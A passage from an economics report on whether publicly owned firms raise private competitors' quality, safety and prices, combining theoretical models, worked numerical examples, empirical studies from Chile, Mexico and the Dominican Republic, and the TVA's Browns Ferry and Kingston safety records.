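The market reaches the efficient outcome only if buyers' valuations are spread evenly or follow one of a few other special patterns. Otherwise, Laine and Ma find that both firms' qualities are too high or both are too low. When both are too low, a public firm that commits to a higher quality before its rival chooses will lead the private firm to raise its quality too, and welfare rises. Among these models, this is the clearest case of a public firm's standard improving a private firm's.

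An efficient outcome depends on the public firm caring about total welfare. If the firm puts more weight on its customers' gains than on profits, it prices at cost and attracts too many buyers. Efficiency is also harder to reach with more firms, since a public firm with two private rivals has only one price to steer buyers among three services.

### When quality is a one-off cost

Laine and Ma assume that the cost of quality rises with the number of customers, as with nursing in a hospital. A safer design or a better curriculum, however, costs about the same no matter how many people use it. Ishibashi and Kaneko's 2008 model has one-off costs like these, and assumes that all buyers value quality equally but live at different distances from the firms. According to Poyago-Theotoky's summary, the public firm in this model provides too little quality and the private firm too much.

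An invented example shows how a public firm can strengthen a private rival's incentive to raise quality. A million buyers are spread evenly along a road, with a public firm at one end and a private firm at the other. Travelling the whole road costs $1, each buyer values a unit of quality at $1, and a firm pays $1.5 million × *s²* to reach quality *s*. The best outcome is a quality of 0.17 at both firms. But the public firm always charges the same price as its rival, so that buyers compare only quality and distance. If the private firm improves by one unit, it can therefore charge $1 more, whereas against another profit-seeking firm it could charge only 33 cents more.

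The private firm therefore sets its quality at 0.44 and gets two-thirds of the buyers. The public firm sets its quality at only 0.11, because its spending benefits just the remaining third. If the public firm raised its quality by another 0.1, the private firm would cut its own by 0.05, because it would have fewer customers to pay for quality improvements.

Poyago-Theotoky reports that the government can improve the outcome by selling part of the public firm, but can't reach the best one this way because it has only one tool, the number of shares it sells, to correct several faults.

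### When the standard is a burden on the buyer

When a standard demands something of buyers, a rival can compete by offering a lower one. *Educational standards in private and public schools* (Brunello and Rocco, 2007) begins with an Italian scandal in which private schools gave paying students exam answers in advance and falsified their attendance records. In the paper's model, a school's standard is the achievement it requires for graduation. Graduates of a demanding school earn more, but meeting its standard takes effort, especially from less able students. The free public school sets its standard first, then one private school chooses its standard and fee.

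If the public standard is low, the private school sets the highest standard allowed and charges able students for it. Once the public standard passes a certain threshold, the private school makes more money by dropping to the lowest standard allowed and selling an easier diploma. This jump is partly a result of the model's simplicity, since it has only one private school, and costs and effort rise in proportion to the standard. But the incentive is more general, because a demanding public school draws away students who want a high standard and leaves private schools to serve those who want an easier diploma.

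Voters choose the public standard, and a family prefers a high one if the extra earnings outweigh the extra effort and tax. Brunello and Rocco estimate that moving from the lowest standard to the highest raises earnings by about 1 percent in the United States and 3.7 percent in Italy, while the extra tax is 2.3 and 2.1 percent of income, respectively. Allowing for differences in ability, they find that 47 percent of American families and 54 percent of Italian families prefer the high standard. Their model therefore predicts better private schools in the United States and better public schools in Italy.

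That fits the pattern Brunello and Rocco set out to explain, but the majorities are narrow. The American estimate comes from a single study of how strictly schools grade, and an estimate above 2.3 percent would reverse the prediction. The Italian estimate compares vocational, technical and academic schools, which differ in more than their standards. Brunello and Rocco warn that the result is sensitive to measurement errors.

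### A worked example with safety

None of these models is specifically about safety, but the road example is easy to adapt. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose *s* now measures a firm's safety. Each unit is still worth $1 to every buyer, and a safety level of *s* costs the firm $0.5 million × *s²*, a third as much as the same level of quality did. This time the public firm also sets its price to make a profit, so it differs from a private firm only in its choice of safety.

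Once both firms have chosen their safety levels, *s₁* and *s₂*, competition leads each to charge $1 plus a third of its lead in safety. A firm that charges $1 serves half a million buyers, and a firm with a higher price serves proportionately more, because it can charge more only by being safer. In millions of dollars, the private rival's profit is

*½ × (1 + (s₂ − s₁)/3)² − ½ × s₂²*

It adds safety until another dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar, which gives its best response:

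*s₂ = 0.375 − 0.125 × s₁*

If both firms follow this rule, they settle at a safety level of 0.33 and each earns about $444,000. If the government then orders the public firm to raise its safety level to 0.8, the rival's best response is to lower its own to about 0.28, because it has lost customers and spending on safety brings in less. It cuts its price from $1 to about 83 cents, keeps 41 percent of the buyers and earns about $300,000. If it matched the public firm instead, it would win back its customers and gain about $160,000 in revenue, but the extra safety would cost $282,000, so its profit would be only $180,000.

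Competition alone therefore leaves one safe firm and one less safe firm. Average safety still rises from 0.33 to 0.58, because 59 percent of buyers now use the public firm, but the rival's customers are less safe than they were. The effect on outsiders depends on how the danger arises. If the danger depends on the least careful firm, as flooding depends on the lowest point of a river embankment, the government's order has made outsiders less safe.

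### What would make the rival match

The simplest way to make the rival match is to impose a floor. If a rule, or a buyer too large to lose, requires every firm to meet a standard of 0.8, the rival complies as long as $180,000 a year is better than leaving the market. A government can impose a floor without owning a firm, but a public firm already operating at 0.8 makes this easier by showing that the standard is workable and by being able to serve the rival's customers if the rival closes.

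The public firm's managers may not want its rival to match their safety standard. The public firm earns about $370,000 while its rival lags behind, but only $180,000 once the rival catches up. Managers whose bonuses depend on profit would have a reason to keep their safety methods to themselves.

Other changes would also lead the rival to change its safety level. In the table, the public firm's level stays at 0.8. "Harm to outsiders" means that each unit of safety saves non-customers 60 cents for every customer served. At that rate, the best level for both firms is 0.8. If only buyers' safety mattered, it would be 0.5.

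| Change | Rival's safety |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Buyers can see only half of any difference in safety | 0.15 |
| Firms pay for their harm to outsiders | 0.43 |
| Safety costs half as much | 0.63 |
| Firms pay for harm and safety costs half as much | 1.42 |
| A rule or large buyer requires 0.8 | 0.80 |

The example generously assumes that buyers can see how safe each firm is. If they could see nothing, the rival would spend nothing on safety. Better information would help, but even if buyers were fully informed, the rival would choose a safety level of only 0.28. Buyers would have to value a unit of safety at $2.40 instead of $1 for the rival to choose 0.8.

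Making firms pay for the harm they cause has a similar effect to making buyers care more. Even when firms pay for all of it, the rival reaches only 0.43, because price competition passes much of the gain from its safety on to buyers.

Cheaper methods would do more. If the public firm developed a technique that halved the cost of safety and gave it away, the rival would raise its standard to 0.63, and it would match 0.8 if the cost fell by about 58 percent. Combining the halved cost with liability would take the rival well beyond 0.8, although neither is enough alone. These figures depend on the invented costs, but the two measures would strengthen each other in any similar market, because liability makes safety more valuable to a firm and the new technique makes it cheaper.

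A regulator could also fix prices, as many governments do for hospitals. If both firms had to charge $1, they could attract customers only by being safer. The rival would then choose a safety level of 0.5 whatever the public firm did, so its choice would result from the price rule alone.

Hospital models with fixed prices also give mixed results. In Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe's model, as described by Poyago-Theotoky, allowing a private hospital to enter generally raises quality, but the entrant differentiates itself from the public hospital to soften competition. In Ghandour and Straume's model, stronger competition raises quality at a private hospital that receives public money, but a higher fixed price lowers quality at the public hospital.

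### Pollution

In pollution models, a private firm weighs its sales, its costs and any tax on its emissions, while the public firm also weighs the harm that the whole industry's pollution does to outsiders.

Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón (2006), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Environmental Policy*, were among the first to study this, and they asked whether the government should sell its firm. Poyago-Theotoky explains that an emissions tax makes firms clean up but also produce less, which worsens the shortage of output that a public firm corrects. As in the output models, selling the public firm can therefore lower welfare unless there are many private firms. In this model, the sale lowers pollution because the industry produces less.

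Firms in that model clean up after production, for instance by fitting filters to chimneys. A private firm keeps cleaning until removing one more tonne of pollution costs as much as the tax on that tonne. The public firm's own clean-up doesn't enter into this calculation, so it has no direct effect on how much the private firm cleans.

The same is true when firms can switch to cleaner methods of production. Gil-Moltó and Varvarigos (2014), in *Environmental Investments in Mixed vs Private Oligopoly*, assume that cleaner methods cost more per unit and that the government spends its tax revenue on cleaning up. If the tax is *t* per unit of emissions and *d* measures how well the government's clean-up works, each firm's emissions per unit of output are

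*private firm: 1 / (4t²)*

*public firm: 1 / (4 × (1 + t(1 − d))²)*

With a tax of 0.8 and *d* at 0.5, the private firm emits 0.39 per unit and the public firm 0.13. The formula for the private firm's emissions has no term for the public firm. Without a tax, the private firm would not cut its emissions at all, while the public firm would still cut its emissions per unit to a quarter of the uncontrolled level.

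The public firm does change how much its rivals produce. Suppose this tax applies to two firms and the price equals 3 minus their total output. If both firms seek profit, each makes 0.46 units and emits 0.18. If one is public, the private firm makes 0.43 units and emits 0.17. The private firm's emissions fall by about 6 percent because it sells less, not because it has become cleaner. The industry's emissions fall by a third, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the public firm.

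Gil-Moltó and Varvarigos find that selling the public firm makes production dirtier on average, but the effect on total pollution depends on the number of private firms. When there are few, pollution can fall after a sale because output falls. When there are many, output and pollution both rise. For numbers in between, and in the example with one rival, output falls but pollution rises.

A public firm can also influence its rivals' emissions through the government's choice of policy. Bárcena-Ruiz, Dong and Garzón, in *Privatization and environmental policy in a mixed oligopoly*, let the government choose whether to sell its firm and how to control pollution. The government keeps the firm and taxes emissions when competition is weak, keeps the firm and sets an emission standard when competition is moderate, and sells the firm when competition is strong. Private firms would clean up differently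 under a tax than under a standard, but they would be responding to the policy. An earlier version of *Mixed Oligopoly and Environmental Policy*, in which the government sets only a standard, finds that the government should sell the firm in a wider range of cases than if it ignored pollution.

Shared research gives the public firm a more direct influence. Poyago-Theotoky describes a 2021 model by Lee and Park in which firms invest in cleaner technology before they decide how much to produce, and some of what each firm learns leaks to the others. In the model, when research is inefficient, the government should sell its firm if little knowledge leaks and keep it if a lot does. When research is efficient, the government should keep the firm in either case and subsidise research instead of taxing emissions. But where polluting costs nothing, a private firm will copy a cleaner method only if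 it is cheaper to run.

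## What public competitors did to private firms in medicines, milk and schools

In the models, a private firm may improve, do nothing or get worse when a public rival appears. Economists can't tell from the TVA which response is most common, because too much else changed in the 1930s. They have since studied countries where public sellers opened in many places at different times, using the places that didn't have one yet to estimate what would have happened without one. The comparison fails if officials opened shops first in towns where prices were already about to fall, so a study needs some reason to think the timing was close to random.

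### Why Chile's private pharmacies raised their prices

A scandal in 2008 exposed price-fixing by Chile's three largest pharmacy chains, which have about 80 percent of the market. In October 2015 a mayor responded to public anger by opening a pharmacy run by the local government. The mayor's popularity soared, and mayors from every party did the same. By the end of 2018, 146 of Chile's 344 counties had a public pharmacy. In *The Economics of the Public Option*, Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024) measured how these pharmacies affected private ones. A public option is a publicly provided service that customers can choose instead of a private one.

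The public pharmacies charged about a third of the private price for the same drug. They are non-profits by law, and most buy through a state agency that also negotiates for public hospitals. But they were much less convenient. Each county had only one, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. The public pharmacies stocked about two products per active ingredient, compared with about 15 at private ones, and had shorter opening hours and longer waits.

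The counties that opened a public pharmacy were richer and more populous than the others, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Atal and colleagues relied instead on the order in which the pharmacies opened. Larger counties and those with left-wing mayors tended to open earlier, but the order was otherwise little related to local incomes or the local drug market, and some pharmacies opened late because their sanitary permits took longer than expected. The data covered monthly prices and sales of 176 active ingredients in 66 local markets from 2014 to 2018.

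Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies in the same market were selling 3.8 percent less and charging 1 percent more. Losing customers can lead a firm to raise its price. Suppose, for example, that a private pharmacy pays $4 for a box of pills. Sixty of its customers would pay up to $10 to buy nearby, and forty would pay up to $8. At $8 it sells 100 boxes and earns $400, while at $10 it sells 60 and earns $360, so it charges $8. A cheap public pharmacy across town then attracts twenty of the customers who would pay only $8. The private pharmacy would now earn $320 at $8 but still $360 at $10, so it raises its price. If the public pharmacy were just as convenient and charged $7, nobody would pay the private one more than $7, and its price would fall.

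Economists call the split between bargain hunters and loyal customers market segmentation. Atal and colleagues base their explanation on a 2008 theory by Chen and Riordan, in which a new competitor has two opposite effects on a firm's price. The firm has a reason to cut its price because it is losing customers, but it also has a reason to raise it if the remaining customers care less about price. In Chile the second effect was slightly stronger.

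Convenience seems to explain why so few people switched to public pharmacies for a discount of two-thirds. *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026), a study of the price-fixing itself, cites a 2006 report by Chile's consumer agency that found nearness mattered more than price when people chose a pharmacy. Private pharmacies close to a public one lost more sales than those farther away (4.4 percent against 3.2) and raised their prices less (0.7 percent against 1.3). One would expect both results if being nearby made the public pharmacy a realistic alternative for more of their customers. A similar test using product range is hard to interpret because the article's estimates show private prices rising more where the public pharmacy had a relatively wide range, but its text describes the opposite.

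Customers still saved money overall. Public pharmacies took 3.9 percent of purchases at about a third of the price, which cut the country's potential spending on medicines by 2.6 percent. Higher prices on the remaining purchases offset about one percentage point of that saving. People who switched saved an average of $144 a year, or about $551 if they had a chronic illness, while those who stayed with private pharmacies paid an average of $2.20 more.

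A public pharmacy in the average county saved residents about $179,000 a year and lost the municipality about $164,000. The savings exceeded the loss by only 8.6 percent, which is too thin a margin to rely on. *The Economics of the Public Option* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, put the margin at 52 percent. The $164,000 is a small difference between estimates of extra municipal spending and extra revenue. Each estimate has a standard error worth more than $500,000 a year in the average county, though the two errors may partly cancel. The $164,000 is at least plausible, since local newspapers reported running costs of $85,000 to $125,000 a year, not counting the drugs.

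Columbia Business School's summary of the study connects it to American proposals for a public health insurer, which advocates expect to lower private premiums. The Chilean result suggests that premiums could instead rise a little if the public plan attracted only the people who cared most about price.

### Why Mexico's private milk got cheaper

The Mexican government has sold cheap milk since about 1944 and now does so through a company called Liconsa. Like Chile's public medicines, Liconsa's milk is much cheaper than private brands, at about a third of their average price, but inconvenient to buy. Customers need a ration card, can buy only once a week, and may have to queue at 6:30 in the morning. In a blind tasting, people rated it below private milk. Yet Jiménez-Hernández and Seira found in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (2022) that it lowered the price of private brands.

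Jiménez-Hernández and Seira used data from a market-research company that visited households twice a week and recorded the food they had bought. The main sample had 11,748 households in 36 metropolitan areas between 2010 and 2014. The government opened hundreds of new milk shops in these areas in 2013 and 2014 as part of a campaign against hunger. The researchers divided the map into hexagons with five-mile sides and compared purchases in each hexagon before and after a shop opened. A year later, households were 10 percentage points more likely to buy government milk and 3 points less likely to buy private milk. After two years, the average price they paid for private milk had fallen by 2.3 percent. The prices of soft drinks, yogurt and cereal didn't change, which makes it less likely that the shops opened where demand for food was falling.

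If people switch to cheaper brands, the average price they pay can fall even when shop prices stay the same. This affects the paper's second comparison, in which households about 6 kilometres closer to a government shop paid 3 percent less for private milk. About three-quarters of that difference disappeared when Jiménez-Hernández and Seira compared only purchases of the same type of milk. Private milk that closely resembled the government's was 5 percent cheaper for the nearer households, while other private milk was only 1 percent cheaper, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

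Other evidence comes from August 2013, when the government raised the price of its milk by 33 centavos a litre after inflation. Private brands went up by 34 centavos in the same week or a week later. The government had started paying farmers more two months earlier, which might have raised the private companies' costs. But private prices did not change until the government's shop price did, and the largest companies control their own supply chains. The timing is good evidence that the companies were watching the government's price, though the increase was nationwide, so there was no unaffected region for comparison.

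Liconsa's budget was $514 million in 2015, and the government pays 40 to 50 percent of the cost of the milk. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira built a model to compare the shops with other ways of spending the same money. If households got cash instead, private prices would rise by 2.4 percent and buyers would lose the equivalent of 12 percent of the programme's cost. If they got vouchers for private milk, the companies would raise their prices and keep about a quarter of the subsidy. Richer households rarely use the shops and would be better off with cash, but the lower private prices under the programme offset about three-quarters of what they lose by not getting it. These comparisons count only buyers' gains, not the companies' lost profits.

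### Schools that closed and schools that improved

Private pharmacies in Chile earned margins of about 40 percent, so they could lose some customers and stay open. Private schools in the Dominican Republic were less able to survive losing pupils. Before 2013, almost 40 percent of urban pupils attended private schools, while many public schools were so full that they taught in half-day shifts. Danilo Medina won the presidency in 2012 after promising to spend 4 percent of GDP on education, and spending rose from 2.5 to 4 percent in a single year. The government planned to add 78 percent more public classrooms but built a little less than half of the planned number.

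*The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets* (Dinerstein, Morales and colleagues, 2022, preliminary draft) studies what happened to private schools when public schools were built nearby. Officials assigned builders to schools by lottery. Most builders were individuals and some were established firms, and some kinds of builder finished faster than others, so whether a neighbourhood got its school early or late depended partly on luck. The study compares places that were all due to receive a school. This is a stronger design than the Chilean or Mexican one, because the lottery didn't depend on whether local private schools were already in trouble.

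On average, a neighbourhood lost 0.7 private schools after a new public one opened, and weaker schools were somewhat more likely to close. The private schools that survived cut their fees and raised their value-added, a measure of how much a school improves its pupils' test scores. Dinerstein and colleagues explain the lower fees with a model of how families choose schools. When a cheap private school closes, its price-conscious families look for another school, so the remaining private schools can gain pupils by charging less. In Chile, by contrast, the public pharmacy took price-conscious customers out of the private market.

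The effect on learning is less certain. Neilson, Dinerstein and Otero (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Improved Public Provision*, reported that the new public schools raised test scores in both sectors. The 2022 draft found no overall effect on local pupils' scores, even though pupils in public schools got more hours of teaching. It attributes this to many pupils moving to new public schools that were worse than average, which cancelled out the improvement in the surviving private schools. The draft doesn't compare these effects with the cost of construction.

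The new Dominican public schools had the lowest value-added of any group, so the private schools were not catching up with a better public rival. They fit Laine and Ma's model better, in which a private firm does best by aiming well above a weak public one. In Pakistan, Bau, Das and colleagues tested what happens when the public schools themselves improve. They studied villages that had several public and private schools and clear boundaries, so that families in one village rarely used schools in another. Randomly chosen villages received grants for their public schools. Four years later, test scores in those public schools were 0.2 standard deviations higher than in other villages, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Scores in the private schools of the same villages were higher by the same amount. This is the only one of the four studies in which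 private firms appear to have matched an improvement by public ones, and the grants went to existing schools, not to a new public competitor.

### When a private firm wants the public service to be crowded

A public service that is too small to meet demand may not put much pressure on private firms, and *Luck Out or Outpay?* (Mekonnen, 2026) shows that it can even help a private firm charge more. In the paper's model, one private firm with no production costs competes with a free public service that has a fixed number of places. If too many people apply, the service holds a lottery. Each person must choose between the lottery and the private firm.

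Suppose 100 people want the same medical treatment. Twenty-five value it at $1, fifty at $4 and twenty-five at $11. Without a public clinic, the firm charges $4 and earns $300 by serving the 75 people who value the treatment at $4 or more. The government then opens a free clinic with 25 places, allocated by lottery, and expects the 25 people who value the treatment at $1 to fill it. But people who value it at $4 gain nothing by buying it at that price, so they would enter the lottery too.

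The firm could earn $100 by cutting its price to $2 and keeping half of them, but it does better by letting them all go. Then 75 people apply for 25 places, so each has a one-in-three chance. That chance is worth $3.67 to somebody who values the treatment at $11, so that person will pay up to $7.33 to be sure of getting it. The firm charges that price and earns $183. Buyers as a group are slightly worse off than before the clinic opened.

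The size of the clinic makes a large difference. The 25-place row below is Mekonnen's, and the others apply the same reasoning to different numbers of places:

| Free places | Private price | Chance of a free place | Buyers' total gain | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | none | $175 | $300 |
| 10 | $9.53 | 13% | $67 | $238 |
| 25 | $7.33 | 33% | $167 | $183 |
| 50 | $3.67 | 67% | $333 | $92 |

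A clinic with 10 places leaves buyers much worse off than no clinic would, because the private price more than doubles and few people win the lottery. That price doesn't fall below its original $4 until the clinic has about 48 places. The firm's profit falls as the clinic grows, so it would still prefer no clinic.

More generally, Mekonnen proves that the firm always sends enough people to the public service to keep it oversubscribed, whatever its capacity, provided that it can't serve everyone. People who rely on the public service always gain when it expands, because their chance of a place goes up. Private customers gain only if the price falls, which depends on how much different people value the treatment. If valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $1 and the public service can serve a share *k* of the population, then

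*private price = (1 − k) / 2*

so every extra place lowers the price, from 50 cents with no public service to 25 cents when it can serve half the population. In the clinic example the price goes up because a minority values the treatment far more than everybody else does.

Competition weakens private firms' incentive to crowd the public service. A firm that turns customers away loses their business, but the longer queue lets its rivals charge more too, so the firm gets only part of the benefit. The incentive disappears when there are very many firms. It also disappears if people can try the lottery first and buy privately if they lose, since they no longer have to give up the free service to be sure of treatment.

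Neither the Chilean nor the Mexican study was designed to test this. Chile's private pharmacies may have raised their prices because their most price-sensitive customers had left, regardless of public queues. Mexico's public milk shops did have queues and limits on how much each family could buy, but private milk still became cheaper. Three companies sell at least 90 percent of the private milk in most of the large cities, so Mekonnen's model would predict that they have some incentive, but a weaker one than a monopolist would have.

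### What decides how private firms respond

Capacity is one difference between the countries. Private prices rose in Chile, where public pharmacies had only about 4 percent of sales by the end of 2018, and fell in Mexican cities, where government milk had 13 percent of the market. But these are only two markets, and they differ in many other ways.

Dinerstein and colleagues used their model to estimate how much Dominican pupils would learn if the public school programme had been smaller or larger. A small expansion lowers average learning, because pupils move to weaker public schools before many private schools react. Learning starts to rise once the expansion is slightly larger than the real one, and peaks at just under three times the real size. If the new public schools were better, the best size would be closer to twice the real one, because a very large number of good public schools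 would also drive good private schools out of business.

The quality gap matters too, but a bad public product can still discipline its rivals, as Mexico's government milk did. In Atal and colleagues' model, private prices are more likely to rise when the people who most value the private pharmacy least want to use the public one. Mexican shoppers were less divided between public and private milk. More than a tenth of the richest households bought government milk in a given month, and about half of all the households that bought it also bought private milk. A private brand that raised its price could therefore lose sales to the government even among customers who kept buying the brand. The price difference was largest for close substitutes, which had the most sales to lose.

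Customers also have to know that the public service exists. When Atal and colleagues surveyed people leaving private pharmacies in Santiago, about three in ten didn't know that their county had a public one. Whether better information would lower private prices depends on who receives it. If it reaches only people who already hunt for bargains, more of them switch to the public pharmacy and private pharmacies have even less reason to keep prices down. If loyal customers learn that the same pill costs a third as much at the public pharmacy, some of them might start to leave when private pharmacies raise prices.

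Quality is harder to observe than price. Parents, for example, can't easily see how much a school adds to what their child would have learned anyway. Only the two school studies measured the quality of private service directly, through test scores. In Chile, the nearest measure was the number of products that private pharmacies stocked, which didn't change. Atal and colleagues also found no clear reduction in avoidable hospital stays or deaths from conditions such as diabetes and asthma. Among people with public insurance, their estimates rule out reductions larger than 4 to 13 percent, depending on the measure, but not smaller ones. The Mexican study found no change in the number of products or companies on the market. None of these figures would show whether a pharmacist dispensed the wrong drug or a dairy shipped a contaminated batch.

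## How safely publicly owned firms themselves operate

A public firm has to operate safely itself to raise private competitors' safety standards, because a competitor that copied a careless firm would be careless too. It can push down their prices even with a worse product, as Mexico's milk shops did. Public firms have a mixed safety record. Many people expect them to be safer because they have no shareholders who gain when managers skimp on inspections, but their managers answer to politicians who often want low bills and high output.

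### Violations of clean air and water law

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared American public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal laws. They used Environmental Protection Agency records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The study also covered 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people between 2010 and 2013, of which governments owned 89 percent.

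They adjusted for differences such as a facility's size, local incomes, the source of the water, the state, and whether the facility had broken the rules the year before. Publicly owned facilities still did worse on all four measures:

| Measure, per year | Average facility | Extra if publicly owned | Increase relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals breaking any clean-air rule | 11% | 1 percentage point | 9% |
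| Plants and hospitals that were "high-priority violators" | 5% | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Health violations per water utility | 0.15 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Monitoring violations per water utility | 0.69 | 0.18 | 29% |

High-priority violators are facilities that fail, often repeatedly, to meet a core duty such as a pollution limit. A monitoring violation is a failure to test the water on time, analyse the samples properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations are the best evidence of how well a utility is managed, because even a well-run utility can exceed a health limit if it draws from a dirty river.

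Chance is unlikely to explain any of these gaps, but the clean-air gaps are small. If about 11 in 100 private plants and hospitals break a rule in a given year, about 12 in 100 public ones do. This estimate compares facilities with the same record the year before. Facilities that broke a rule one year were 52 percentage points more likely to break one the next, so the gap probably builds up over time, to about two points by a rough calculation.

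When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, the clean-air gaps between public and private facilities were no longer distinguishable from chance. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro say its results are broadly consistent with theirs after allowing for differences in method. Governments also tend to be providers of last resort, so some public hospitals and water systems may have started in worse condition than private ones. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

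The evidence on punishment is weaker. Among plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act, public ones were about 20 percent less likely than private ones to be fined, but only about 1 percent less likely to receive any sanction at all, which is no real difference. Water regulators were 3 percent less likely to take formal action against a public utility than against a private one, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 18 times in 100 even if ownership had no effect. Konisky and Teodoro count this result as support because their data cover nearly every facility in the country, but complete records don't remove the luck in who gets caught in a particular year.

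Even a small difference in how often regulators punish violations could change what managers do. Suppose complying with a rule costs a power plant $1 million a year, and the fine for violating it is $4 million. If the regulator fines 30 percent of private violators but only 24 percent of public ones, the expected fine is $1.2 million for a private plant and $960,000 for a public one, so only the private plant saves money by complying.

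Public managers may also find it harder to pay for compliance. A private company can often pass the expense on to its customers, and a private monopoly can ask its state commission for higher rates. A public manager needs politicians to approve a rate increase or a bigger budget, and they may prefer to spend the money on something voters notice. Customers or taxpayers pay any fine, and they are the people the regulator is trying to protect. The regulator can rarely close a public facility. As Konisky and Teodoro put it, the EPA could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

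Part of this argument comes from a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who thought that large public enterprises and widespread regulation might be incompatible. They suggested that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave the businesses in private hands. If they were right, a government that owned a firm to set a safety standard would find it harder to enforce a standard on that firm.

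### Browns Ferry and Kingston

Much of the earlier research on governments regulating themselves concerns the TVA, whose low rates had once made it a model for private companies. According to Konisky and Teodoro, a 1985 case study by Robert Durant found that the agency had resisted carrying out both the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Its federal status helped it do so. In 1976 the Supreme Court held in *Hancock v. Train* that Kentucky could not make federal plants, including the TVA's, obtain state air-pollution permits, and Congress had to change the law the next year. In a separate dispute over endangered species, the TVA lost in court over its Tellico Dam but then won an exemption from Congress. Private utilities also fought environmental rules, but they could not claim federal status.

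Nuclear safety had a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 22 March 1975 a worker at the TVA's Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around some cables and set fire to the foam that sealed them. The fire shut down two reactors and badly damaged power, control and instrument wiring. Both reactors were still out of service, with their fuel removed, when an NRC review group published its lessons from the fire almost a year later in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976).

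NIRS's *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear* reports that the fire at this TVA plant led to a new code for every American reactor, designed so that no single fire could prevent operators from shutting a reactor down safely. The regulator thus required private owners to apply a lesson from a public firm's accident. NIRS also accuses the NRC of letting the TVA restart the reactor where the fire began without meeting that code. NIRS is an anti-nuclear group, but the NRC itself later caught workers at Browns Ferry deliberately skipping fire patrols that were replacing broken equipment.

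POGO's *NRC Fines Nuclear Power Plant for Fire Safety Violation* reports that the TVA paid a $140,000 fine for the missed patrols. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts earns that much in three and a half hours if its power sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. The fine could hardly have changed the agency's finances, so any effect must have come through embarrassment or closer inspection.

The TVA's worst environmental accident happened at its Kingston coal plant, about 40 miles west of Knoxville. On 22 December 2008 a dike there gave way and released 5.4 million cubic yards of wet coal ash onto neighbouring land and into the Emory River, enough to cover a football field almost half a mile deep. The TVA had spent $77 million on the spill by March 2009. Power Magazine reported an estimate of $675 million to $975 million for the full clean-up, or $75 to $108 for each of the roughly nine million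 people the TVA supplied with power.

The TVA's chief executive had the agency's lawyers hire an engineering firm, AECOM, to find the cause of the collapse. AECOM blamed a weak layer under the pond, the amount of water in the ash, the weight of the growing pile and the practice of building new dikes on top of old ash. The TVA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog, accepted that explanation. According to Power Magazine's *TVA OIG Report*, it found that the TVA could have prevented the collapse by heeding warnings that went back twenty years. It also criticised the TVA for leaving its ash ponds outside its own dam-safety programme.

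The inspector general also found that managers had kept their own practices out of AECOM's study. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the TVA had narrowed the inquiry to limit its legal liability. An earlier interim report, summarised by Claims Journal (2009), faulted the TVA for inaccurate statements to the media, slow handling of victims' claims and failure to adopt federally recommended emergency communication procedures.

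The TVA's board also commissioned a report from its own lawyers. Ide and Blanco's (2009) *A Report to the Board of Directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority* covered ash storage at all eleven TVA coal plants. Fox News' *Report States Tennessee Valley Authority Unable to Properly Manage Coal Ash Storage* quotes their conclusion that the "necessary systems, controls and culture were not in place". The TVA Office of the Inspector General later said that staff had left erosion and standing water untreated, and that dike inspectors had no formal training.

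Private utilities also spill ash, as Duke Energy did into North Carolina's Dan River in 2014, so the Kingston spill can't show that public firms are more dangerous. It does show that removing shareholders does not by itself make a firm safe, because the TVA neglected its dikes even though nobody there could keep the money saved. Pressure to keep rates low may have contributed, but the inquiries mostly blamed ignored warnings and weak procedures. Public ownership helped afterwards, because an official inside the agency could publish a report that contradicted its managers.

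### When reactors passed to new owners

The sale of American nuclear reactors tested the opposite fear, that owners who want profit will neglect safety. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which charged market prices for power instead of regulated rates. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at those that kept their owners, and found that the sold reactors generated more electricity and that their safety improved.

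Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money in a competitive market. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales for each day an emergency keeps it shut. A utility with regulated rates had less to lose, because its return depended little on how well the reactor ran.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a critique published in *Energy Economics* in 2019, re-examines unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures in this research. After correcting what it describes as errors in data and method, it finds a much smaller improvement, and none distinguishable from chance if 2008 and 2009 are left out. A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. But the critique does not find the decline in safety that some policymakers had predicted. Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests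 that nuclear safety is no worse*, also leads with the cautious conclusion that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

The sales provide little direct evidence about government ownership, because most of the sellers were regulated companies with private shareholders. They provide more evidence about when profit and safety go together. An emergency shutdown stops production, so the owner loses money immediately. But a cracked ash dike costs its owner nothing until it fails, and then much of the damage falls on the neighbours. The nuclear result is therefore not evidence about the kind of neglect that led to Kingston, and it may not extend to a rare reactor disaster that would cost more than the owner could pay.

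### State and township coal mines in China

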